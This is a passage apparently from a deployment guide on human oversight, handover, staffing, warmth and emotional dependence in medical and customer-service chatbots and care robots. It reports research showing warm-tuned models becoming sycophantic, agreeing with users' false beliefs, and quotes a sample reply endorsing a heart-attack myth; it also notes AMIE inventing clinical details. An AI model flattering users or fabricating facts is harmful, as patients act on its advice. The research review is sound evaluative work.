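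Live oversight in AMIE's clinic study required one doctor per conversation, while for Mo, the chatbot from the French health insurer Alan, doctors only had to rate each message promptly. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports that doctors rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages as poor and hid another 3 from the patient. A doctor who hid a message had to take over the conversation. After each conversation, a doctor also read the whole exchange and wrote to the patient. Requiring a rating for each message gives doctors a reason to keep looking when only about one message in 400 needs hiding, but it can't guarantee that they read every message carefully.

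Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested approval before release in more detail in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. They built a version of Google's AMIE that questions the patient but may not give individual medical advice. A second model checks each reply for such advice and can revise it up to three times. When the conversation ends, the system writes a note with a diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor then reads the case when convenient, edits the note or message, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

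The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 text-only cases. For comparison, 20 early-career doctors and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job under the same restriction. More experienced doctors supervised AMIE and both groups without knowing which cases came from AMIE. The supervisors sent AMIE's message, often after editing it, in 93.3% of cases. Supervision took about 40% less doctor time than a full text consultation, but the consultation time came from an earlier study.

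The supervising doctors' edits did not reliably improve AMIE's work. Independent doctors judged that the edits failed to improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of cases, including 21.7% where they made it worse. They also judged that the supervising doctor had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. The supervisors found editing mentally demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

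Approval was still useful, because the supervising doctors consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented. They also often added advice to seek more urgent care, which the ratings may not have captured well. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, so the doctors had more chances to spoil a correct diagnosis than to fix a wrong one. They had no special training for the task, and several wanted options that the software lacked, such as phoning the patient or calling an ambulance. Still, a hospital should not assume that a doctor who signs a draft has caught its errors. It can test this in a simulation by inserting known mistakes into some drafts and counting how many the doctors correct.

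Approval also makes the patient wait. It suits a rash or a blood pressure reading, but a service that relies on approval still needs an alarm that brings in a person at once when a patient has crushing chest pain.

### What the human needs to know

One of the Alibaba chats shows what a worker needs when taking over. A customer had paid 653 yuan for a product and was refunded only 598. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. After the handover, the worker found a service fee that the customer's refund request had not covered, and returned the rest of the money. But the worker's first message asked the customer to wait without mentioning that a person had taken over.

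A good summary for the worker taking over might read: "The customer paid 653, was refunded 598, and wants the other 55. The agent checked the refund order and told the customer there was no problem. Nobody has checked for fees." The worker can see what the customer wants, what the agent has said, and where to look next. The agent's statements belong in the summary because the worker may have to correct them. Any promise the agent has made, or any alarm that has gone off, should appear at the top.

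Hospital staff often use a format called SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation). Vedadi and colleagues cite evidence that using it routinely makes handovers safer for patients. The ten doctors they interviewed while designing their software all preferred the similar SOAP note, which has separate sections for what the patient reports, measurements, the assessment and the plan. This helps readers see which parts are the system's own conclusions.

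All ten also wanted the full transcript. In one case in the study, AMIE's note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor who read only the note would have had no reason to doubt that conclusion. Reading every transcript takes time, so linking each important statement in the summary to its source message would help.

The human should speak first after the handover and show that they have read the case: "I'm Ana from the refunds team. I can see you're still missing 55 yuan, so I'm checking the fees now." The customer then doesn't have to start again. The chatbot should stay silent from this point so that the customer doesn't get conflicting answers. Mo, for example, never resumes a conversation after a doctor has stopped it.

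Before the human arrives, the system should tell the person that someone is coming, roughly how long it will take, and whether they can close the app without losing their place. "A colleague will be with you shortly" is false if the team comes back at eight in the morning. When nobody is free, the system can offer a callback at a stated time and give the person a case number. A patient also needs to know where to get help sooner and which symptoms should not wait. If the case involves danger and the first person alerted doesn't answer within a set time, the system should alert a second person.

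### How many staff the queue needs

Suppose a service raises 12 alarms an hour and each takes a worker 10 minutes. Two workers would not be enough, even though only two hours of work arrive each hour. Alarms come at irregular intervals, and the workers can't use their idle minutes to deal with alarms that haven't happened yet, so the queue from busy periods keeps growing.

Call centres estimate waits with the Erlang C formula. Let *a* be the hours of work that arrive each hour and *n* the number of staff, with *n* greater than *a*. The chance that a new case has to wait is

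*C* = *W* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)! + *W*), where *W* = (*a*ⁿ/*n*!) × *n*/(*n* − *a*).

The average wait is *C* times the minutes per case, divided by (*n* − *a*). With three workers and *a* = 2, *W* is 4, so *C* is 4/(1 + 2 + 2 + 4), or 44%. At 10 minutes per case, the average wait is 0.44 × 10/1, or 4.4 minutes.

| Workers on duty | Average wait, 10 minutes per case | Answered within 3 minutes, 10 minutes per case | Average wait, 14 minutes per case |
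|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Grows without limit | – | Grows without limit |
| 3 | 4.4 minutes | 67% | 61 minutes |
| 4 | 52 seconds | 90% | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 12 seconds | 98% | 1.2 minutes |

Spain's customer service law sets a target of answering 95% of telephone requests within three minutes. This service needs five workers to meet the same target for its cases, although there is only enough work to keep two fully busy. The workers could use their free time to review old conversations, provided they can stop immediately when a new case arrives.

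The last column shows how much a poor handover can lengthen the wait. If workers need four extra minutes per case to ask for everything again, the average wait with three workers rises from about four minutes to an hour. A single shift might not reach that long-run average, but the queue would keep growing towards it. Cutting false alarms shortens the wait, because each one takes a place in the queue.

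The formula applies only if alarms are independent and nobody gives up waiting. But a wave of scam calls or a broken payment system can set off fifty alarms at once, and waits will then be much longer than those in the table. Anyone who may be in danger should therefore go ahead of people with refund problems, or to a separate team.

### Connecting a suicidal patient to help

When a patient says that she wants to die, a chatbot can show her the number of a crisis line, or staff can connect the call. Showing the number costs little, works at any hour, and leaves the decision with her. But she then has to make the call herself, possibly when she is least able to, and the deployer won't know whether she did.

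It is hard to find good figures on how many people call a number that a chatbot shows them, or direct comparisons with having the chatbot connect the call. The booking buttons in the Portuguese symptom-checker study are a distant parallel. They seemed to help, which fits the idea that some people give up at each extra step, but booking a GP appointment is much easier than telling a stranger about suicidal thoughts.

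In a connected call, a worker asks the patient's permission, stays with her until the crisis line answers, and passes on what she has already said. This can also fail, because the crisis line may have its own queue or the patient may be somewhere she can't talk aloud. She may also leave the chat if she feels pushed.

A sensible arrangement is to show the user a crisis line's number immediately, along with a text option where one exists, and have a worker join the chat and offer to connect them. If the user declines, the worker can keep talking with them. The worker also needs the user's number in case the call drops. In Alan's service, conversations that show signs of mental distress go to a human instead of Mo, and doctors have patients' contact details so they can reach them directly in an emergency. A deployer without such details should ask for a phone number and location early, because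 an ambulance crew would need to know where to go.

Connecting calls also lets a deployer record how many people accept the offer and how many then speak to a counsellor. The deployer could use those numbers to judge whether the extra staff time is worthwhile.

### When customers cannot reach anyone

Some deployers make it hard to reach a human. In June 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, described this problem at banks and other financial companies. Its report *Chatbots in consumer finance* uses the term "doom loops" for conversations in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no route to a person. One customer wanted to make a credit card payment on the day it was due, but the virtual assistant kept sending them in circles, and they expected a late fee. Another had received a demand for a debt they said they didn't owe, and the chatbot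 told them to log in to an account they didn't have.

A system that counted failures and handed the conversation to a human after several would have helped in both cases, if one had been available. The CFPB also found complaints about unreasonable waits to reach staff. It suggested that some companies may prefer automation because a machine is less likely to waive a fee.

Complaints show that these problems occur, but not how often. The CFPB cites a survey in which 78% of people who had used a chatbot needed a human after it failed them. Inman's *Regulators are tracking complaints about deficient financial chatbots* (2023) traces the figure to UJET, which sells contact-centre software and so has a commercial interest in the result. The survey dates from 2022, before most companies had chatbots built on large language models, and the CFPB now labels its 2023 announcement archived and possibly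 outdated. Current chatbots understand far more of what customers ask, but a customer can still get stuck if the deployer gives the chatbot no way to transfer them to staff.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a deployer that changed course. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* reports that its chatbot helped with two-thirds of customer service requests in 2024, and that Klarna expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. He also said customers should know that there would always be a human if they wanted one.

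Klarna's reversal was smaller than the headlines suggested. According to Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, the company had two new freelance workers at that point, and a spokesperson described it as "very much still AI-first". Klarna had also never stopped using people. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that it was still outsourcing work to a few thousand human staff, whom it hoped to replace with people working flexibly from home. Klarna's case is therefore evidence that a company can regret cutting quality too far, but not that Klarna gave up on automation.

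Deployers that restrict access to human staff have a serious argument. Chatbots save money only when no human handles the conversation. If every customer can reach a person with one click, many will do so before the chatbot can help, and the company will pay for both. The CFPB cites an estimate that a chatbot saves about 70 cents per interaction, which would not pay for many minutes of a worker's time.

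The cost of giving customers easy access to a person depends on how many use it. Suppose a conversation costs $5 with a person, 50 cents with the chatbot alone, and $5.50 when the chatbot hands over to a person. If the chatbot hands over 30% of conversations, the company saves an average of $3 per conversation compared with using only people. If easier access raises that share to 50%, the company still saves $2, and it would break even at 90%. Blocking the extra handovers would save another $1 per conversation. If half of the blocked customers later return to the chatbot and reach a person, that gain falls to 45 cents, not counting losses from customers who close their accounts.

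There is also some evidence that people don't rush to leave a chatbot for a human. Alan's patients could choose between starting with Mo and waiting for a doctor, and 81% of those who answered chose Mo. They gave up little, because a doctor would check the conversation afterwards. Reaching a human through Klarna's chatbot may not have been hard. When the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested it in 2024, it repeated the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him to a human.

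A deployer can test how a visible button for reaching staff affects its total costs by giving the button to a random group of customers. It can then compare the cost of serving them with the cost of serving other customers over several weeks, including repeat contacts and complaints. Where a delay could wipe out someone's savings or harm their health, the deployer should provide the button whatever the comparison shows.

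## Setting how warm the system should be and preventing emotional dependence

Many conversations end without a staff member joining, so the system's manner strongly affects how people feel about the service. Deployers usually want the system to be warm, meaning that people see it as friendly, trustworthy and well-meaning from its replies. Warmth can help a frightened patient to talk, but it can also make a model less accurate and give people a reason to keep coming back after they have got the help they needed.

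### Why deployers want warmth

Suppliers compete on bedside manner. In November 2026, Hippocratic AI (2026) advertised its latest system, Polaris 6 Ultra, as the first healthcare model with "bedside intuition". Warmth is also desirable for clinical reasons, since a patient who expects a lecture may not admit she has stopped taking her tablets.

Some of the best evidence on the effects of warmth comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks and randomly varied how friendly it was. On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the friendlier versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable, but not more helpful. They were also 2.5 points more comfortable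 sharing personal information and relied on the chatbot 2.7 points more, on a measure that includes acting on its advice. A deployer can therefore expect users to find a friendlier system more engaging and likeable, but to disclose only slightly more to it.

People also follow advice from chatbots that have not been made especially warm. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a trial with 2,302 people, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later reported following its advice. Their well-being did not improve as a result. Any loss of accuracy matters if most people act on what a chatbot tells them.

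Chatbots do well when people rate the empathy of single replies. CAPC's *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer* reports that people with cancer preferred empathic statements written by AI to those written by palliative care physicians, possibly because the AI used more positive language. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found that outside raters judged AI replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders.

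Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they believed a message came from a machine. Labelling a message as AI-written does not always cancel the advantage. Ovsyannikova's raters still preferred the AI replies when they knew who had written them, although they were judging replies to someone else. European deployers have to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, so they should expect less benefit than the unlabelled comparisons suggest.

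Ratings of single replies also don't measure how a conversation develops. *Embodied Empathy* (2026) cites a comparison in which licensed therapists encouraged people to say more by asking further questions, while general-purpose chatbots reassured them too much and gave advice too early.

### What warmth costs in accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

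The warm versions had higher error rates on all four tests, with average increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than any of these averages. The researchers also added a sentence to each question expressing the user's feelings or a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

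| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap for the question alone was 6.8 points. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap.

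Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which scored lower on knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. When the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so they attribute the warm models' lower accuracy to warmth rather than to training in general.

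Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. Both kinds of training made the models worse at many tasks. On medical exam questions, the two versions of each model scored within a point of each other. The researchers conclude that the main cause of the declines is a mismatch between casual conversations and the exam-style tests.

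Their experiment is inconclusive. It used nearly ten times as much training data as the Oxford study, so the damage from training itself may have hidden a smaller effect of tone. It also provides little evidence about agreement with users, because even the original models took the user's side more than 93% of the time on that test, which left little room for the rate to rise.

A further experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that tone does matter. They trained the models on two versions of 4,803 examples that were closer to the test tasks. One version was warm throughout, and the other matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when the user was wrong, and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure, uniform warmth lowered scores by 9 to 23 points. The matched tone did better in all three models, scoring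 between 8 points below the original model and 20 above. The loss is therefore probably avoidable, but warmth in every reply is a poor default.

Most deployers set the tone through instructions instead of training, and the effects of instructions are less predictable. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions caused smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy than training did, though one model lost 14 points when users held false beliefs. In Shi and colleagues' tests, an instruction to be warm throughout cut GPT-4o-mini's general-knowledge score from 73% to 62%. The same instruction raised a small Llama model's mathematics score but halved its medical reasoning score. GPT-4o-mini got its best general-knowledge score when told to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. Newer models may cope better, but a deployer can easily check by running its own questions with and without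 the warm instructions.

### Validating a feeling without validating a belief

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject the myth, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

Suppose a man writes to his clinic's chatbot at night: "My chest has been tight for half an hour and I'm scared. My dad died like this. I read that coughing hard stops a heart attack, so I'm doing that." A dangerous reply would be, "That sounds terrifying, and it's great that you're taking action. Keep going and try to stay calm." A better reply would be, "Call 999 now. Coughing won't stop a heart attack. This must be very frightening after what happened to your dad."

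He answers, "Please don't tell me I'm wrong. It's the only thing keeping me calm." The chatbot can accept the feeling and still state the fact: "It makes sense that you want to do something. Calling 999 is what will help. Is anyone there who can open the door?" If it says "You're right, do whatever keeps you calm", it approves the belief as well as the feeling. Someone who scored only empathy might give the two replies similar scores.

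More agreement doesn't reliably make a system seem warmer. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Participants found the critical replies least warm, but warmth did not keep rising with agreement, and excessive agreement made the AI look biased and too eager to please. The exception was conflicts in personal relationships, where the most flattering replies seemed warmer again. Users will tell a wellbeing assistant about many such conflicts, so their ratings could reward flattery in the conversations where it is most harmful.

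A deployer should score warmth and accuracy separately. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test for companion chatbots, found that models often substituted warmth for substance, and that a single overall score rewarded them for it. The deployer should also test each important question in four forms: on its own, with the patient expressing sadness, with the patient stating a false belief, and with both. If the answer changes when the patient is sad, the system's instructions need revising.

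### Heavy use, attachment and harm

A deployer that measures only minutes of use can't tell emotional dependence from harmless use. A man who asks a diabetes assistant something every day may just have a lot of questions. A woman may feel sad when her recovery programme's chatbot sends its last message, and be fine a week later. But a widower who skips dinner at his daughter's to write to his insurer's assistant is losing time with family that he needs.

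Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, checked 114 conversations donated by 110 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI for signs of overreliance and, separately, of harm. They found behaviour linked to overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking comfort or leaving important decisions to the chatbot, in 63.2% of the conversations, and visible harm in 10.5%. The real share with harm could be higher, because a transcript shows only the harm that a user mentions, or lower among people who would not donate their chats.

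Why people use a chatbot may be more informative about problematic use than how much they use it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) follows up a five-week experiment in which some participants had to talk with a chatbot about social and emotional matters every day. Their attachment grew during the experiment, but their self-reported dependence did not. A year later, 114 of the original 149 participants answered a survey. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of the link between people's earlier motives and problematic use than frequency of use did. The choice of questionnaire may explain part of this result, because the one the researchers adapted counts turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety as a sign of a problem.

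### What the longer studies found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers from OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot, even after accounting for their starting levels.

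This is the trial's best-known result, but the researchers randomised only the format and topic, while participants decided how long to talk. Lonely people may talk for longer, or long conversations may make people lonelier. Loneliness and time with others both fell slightly over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the season could explain either change. Differences between the randomised groups were small and did not all point the same way. For example, people assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those with a free choice. The 981 participants are the final sample, so the results don't show how people who left early fared.

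Kirk and colleagues' trial gives stronger evidence about cause because the researchers assigned how friendly each participant's chatbot was. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, then added or subtracted it at five strengths. At the friendly end, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. Conversations lasted 5 to 10 minutes, and 89% of participants completed the study.

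People found the friendly versions more engaging than the distant ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People who had the friendly versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a distant one, one more person would show this pattern. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and many people who show it may be fine.

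After a month, friendliness had made no measurable difference to emotional health or social connection. People who talked about their feelings had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who talked about politics. So the trial is good evidence that a friendly manner causes attachment, but not that it harms an average adult within four weeks. The trial wasn't designed to study people who were already unwell.

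Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study, *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them (37%) about a year later, by which time 108 had stopped using the app. Those who used it more at the start still tended to use it more at the end, and those who were more engaged at the end spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. The indirect links between engagement and well-being were very small (0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations), and engagement at the start did not directly predict later well-being.

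The study's results are consistent with chatbots displacing human contact, but they can't show that this happens. The researchers didn't assign participants to use a companion, and they measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey. Some participants might have turned to the app only after their friends had moved away. The 743 people who didn't return could also have been doing much better or much worse than those who did.

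### A therapy chatbot that reduced symptoms

The evidence from treatment is more encouraging. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, an anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder either to a waiting list or to Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers developed with psychologists and psychiatrists. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot users' depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average, anxiety by 31%, and concerns about body image and weight by 19%.

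These are changes among the people who used Therabot, and people on waiting lists often improve too, so the 51% can't all be attributed to the chatbot. Comparing users with a waiting list also can't separate the effect of the therapy from the benefit of having someone or something to talk to. The eating-disorder group had a raised risk but no established disorder, as *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out. Michael Heinz, the Therabot study's first author, warned that no generative AI system was "ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

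It is also unclear how long such gains last. Therabot's evaluation ran for eight weeks, and Suhas and colleagues cite a 2024 review of mental health chatbots that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months.

Therabot's results are compatible with those of the UK trial. The British participants came from the general population and talked about their feelings with a general-purpose model, while Therabot's users had symptoms and received something closer to structured therapy. This suggests that a treatment may help even if friendly conversation alone does not. But these trials did not compare Therabot with an equally friendly chatbot that offered no therapy.

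### What carries over to other services

Most of the evidence on dependence comes from companion apps and general chatbots, whose users can talk about anything for as long as they like. It applies less to a service that limits topics or conversation length.

Users of a therapy app return often, talk about their feelings and may have few other people to talk to, so the attachment findings probably apply to them almost fully, although some attachment may help a patient stay in treatment. The app's developers therefore have to show that patients are getting better, and they can't use high engagement as proof.

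A system that phones patients with heart failure every week is an intermediate case. The hospital decides when it calls, so patients can't turn to it for hours at night. But 5 to 10 minutes a day was enough to create attachment in the UK trial, and some of these patients live alone. The accuracy problem applies more directly, because the patients it calls will often be sad or worried and have mistaken ideas about their tablets.

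A shop's chatbot poses little risk of emotional dependence, because most customers just want a refund. It may still agree with false beliefs. If a customer writes "Your website says I have 60 days", the bot may warmly confirm a policy that doesn't exist, and the shop may then have to honour it. The Oxford results give no sign that angry customers would make this problem much worse.

### Design choices and the evidence for them

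The easiest choice is to stop the system from claiming feelings or friendship. For example, "I'm always glad to hear from you" can become "You can use this service whenever you need help with your plan." The UK trial supports this, because the friendly versions made such claims and caused more attachment without seeming more helpful. But the trial tested the claims together with other behaviours, such as joking and showing personal interest, which may matter more.

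A reasonable target for most services is a system that responds politely to what the person has written but has no personality of its own. The coldest possible system is a poor choice, because 15.8% of the people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the trial felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness and fell at the friendliest extreme, where people seemed to find the chatbot off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 was a little below that peak, so a deployer that makes such a model somewhat friendlier may be moving it towards the level that creates the most attachment.

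Session limits have weaker support. The link between long use and loneliness is only a correlation, and participants in the UK trial became attached even though their sessions were short. A strict cut-off could also leave someone without help in the middle of a crisis. It is probably better to limit sessions by purpose than by length. A chronic-care assistant can end a call once it has covered the symptoms and tablets, and a therapy app can ask a daily user whether the conversations are still helping.

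If chatbots do displace human contact, the Character.AI study supports having them encourage users to contact other people. When the widower mentions the dinner he skipped, the assistant could ask whether he would like to ring his daughter tomorrow. This takes little effort, but no good trial has shown that such suggestions change what lonely people do. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to patterns that recur and build up over time, since a single remark means little. In their tests, openly available models detected 12 of 14 overreliance behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up. A service could start with a gentle question and bring in a member of staff if the pattern continues.

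Designers can plan an ending for some services. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which a single chatbot session reduced distress after a breakup, measured mainly a week later. The trial shows that a service can be useful without inviting people back every day, but not that one session is better than ten, because the control group only filled in questionnaires. Where more sessions are necessary, the system can say at the start how many there will be, and use the last one to summarise progress and name a person to contact. The ending needs care, because in the UK trial sadness at parting rose most in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Saying goodbye made few people feel worse, except among those who used the coldest version, so offering people the chance seems safe.

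People need notice before a service disappears or its personality changes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that after Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users' posts showed more sadness and signs of poor mental health, and some users felt they had lost their companion entirely. The change from GPT-4 to GPT-5 also caused a backlash, but with milder signs of loss. Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and only a pet's loss was expected to cause more mourning.

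In interviews for *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), nearly everyone with an emotional bond to an AI was distressed at the thought of losing the memories they shared with it. Companion users are an extreme group, but a hospital can unintentionally upset its patients in a similar way by accepting a supplier's new model. It should compare the manner of the old and new versions before the switch, tell regular users what will change, and keep their history where the law allows. The supply contract should give the hospital enough warning to do this. The effect of telling users in advance has not yet been tested.

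For some conversations, no setting of warmth is good enough. NEJM AI's *Hippocratic AI's Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI* reports that Shah, the company's chief executive, described a hospice-related use in which the technology did not give families the emotional support they needed. This is only one company's account, but Shah has a commercial incentive to say the opposite. A hospice could still use an automated caller to confirm a delivery of medicine or equipment. But if a daughter answers and says that her father is dying, the call should go to a nurse, even if the system can express sympathy well.

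## Placing an empathic robot with patients or residents

Patients and residents can stroke an empathic robot or hold it on their laps for comfort. For someone who can no longer follow a conversation, touch may be most of the benefit. Paro, a robotic seal, has sensors for touch, light, sound, temperature and posture.

A robot's body also creates problems that a chatbot doesn't have. The robot is still there when the conversation ends, and a resident who can't walk can't get away from it. Its microphones and cameras may run in a bedroom, where they also pick up visitors and staff. A robot that moves can trip people. Lovot, a Japanese companion robot on wheels, follows people and approaches them to be hugged. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* (Hung, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Canadian study of Lovot in which 27% of the 36 participants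 used a walker. Many people who receive robots have dementia and may mistake the robot for an animal or a child.

### Paro in dementia care

Paro has by far the most evidence. It featured in 16 of the 20 studies in *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia*, a meta-analysis covering 1,672 people.

The largest trial, *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017), recruited 415 residents with dementia from 28 Australian care homes. For ten weeks, one group had individual sessions with Paro, another had a plush toy that looked like it, and the third had usual care only. No staff member led the sessions. Residents looked at and talked to Paro more than the toy. On video, the Paro group also showed more pleasure and less agitation than the usual-care group, but scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ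 between the groups.

Paro therefore did clearly better than the toy only at holding people's attention. Griffith University, where the trial's leaders worked, prices Paro at about $8,500, so a home could reasonably try the toy first. *Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Interventions to Improve Sleep in People with Cognitive Impairment* found four Paro trials that measured sleep at night, and only one showed an improvement.

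The Japanese study *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned six group homes to put Paro in the common room for an hour, either once or three times a week, for a month. Staff announced "PARO is here" and stepped in only to help someone reach it or to stop one person from monopolising it. The analysis covered 85 residents. In the homes that had Paro three times a week, the burden that staff reported fell by 3.3 points on a 60-point scale compared with the once-a-week homes. Residents' symptoms also improved more, but that difference was not statistically significant.

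This is weak evidence that Paro works. The study had no group without Paro, and the pandemic stopped recruitment well short of the planned 147 participants. Because there were only six homes to assign, chance also left the two groups quite different at the start, with milder symptoms in the homes that used Paro three times a week. The care workers who scored the residents presumably knew how often Paro was used, since they put it on the table themselves. Takanori Shibata, who invented Paro, co-wrote the paper.

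### Robots for people living alone

ElliQ is a tabletop device with a screen and a moving, lamp-like head, and it starts conversations on its own. *Interaction with ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Companion Robot among Older People* reports interviews with nine users, some recruited through a local Office for Aging that had given people the device. Nine volunteers' accounts can show what living with ElliQ is like, but not whether it makes people less lonely.

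Hyodol, from South Korea, is a soft 20-inch doll that plays the part of a grandchild. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* explains that it responds to petting, gives reminders about meals and medicine, and asks users to hold its hand once they have taken their tablets. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* followed 278 people in areas with few medical services and found that the proportion at high risk of depression fell by 45% after six months. That figure compares the same users before and after, and some of them would probably have improved without the robot, particularly if they got it at a low point.

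A smaller Korean study, Lee's *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (2026), did have a control group. It covered 60 older adults living alone, of whom 30 had an AI care robot and 30 did not. After two months, isolation, loneliness and depression had all improved significantly more in the robot group. In interviews, users spoke of companionship and of getting their daily routine back. Zhang and Qin (2026), in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, say that the study "allocated" people to the groups but don't mention randomisation. Participants also inevitably knew whether they had a robot, which could have affected how lonely they said they were.

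Other studies found less benefit. Zhang and Qin also describe an analysis that sorted Hyodol users into three patterns of engagement. Loneliness and depression fell in some of these groups, but not significantly. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. Their scores on psychological scales did not consistently improve, but four of the five wanted to keep the robot. People can evidently enjoy a robot without becoming measurably less lonely. That enjoyment may be a good enough reason to offer one, provided nobody advertises it as a treatment.

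One of the better positive results comes from a Japanese trial that randomly assigned lonely people living alone to receive a small robot called BOCCO emo, either immediately (36 people) or after a waiting period (37 people). *The impact of encouraging utterances* reports that four weeks with the robot reduced loneliness. But according to *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, the robot was "operator-mediated", and people working behind it provided personal conversation around the clock. The benefit may have come largely from those people, so a council can't assume from this trial that a fully automatic robot would work as well.

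Nearly all of this research is small and short-term. The eight studies in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a 2026 meta-analysis, each had between 24 and 142 participants and lasted 2 to 12 weeks. Studies this short can't show whether people who like a robot in the second month still use it in the sixth.

### Pepper and robots that use language models

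Pepper is a child-sized humanoid robot that shops and hospitals have used to greet visitors. In a reception area, it has roughly the risks of a chatbot, plus those of a machine moving through a busy corridor. Care homes have mostly used it for games.

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* tested the robot Pepper in English and Japanese care homes, using software designed to adapt to residents' cultures. Two groups had the robot for up to 18 hours over two weeks, one with the full software and one with a limited version, while a third group received usual care without a robot. Emotional wellbeing improved relative to usual care. Loneliness fell slightly, but not significantly. Only 33 residents completed the trial, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on loneliness.

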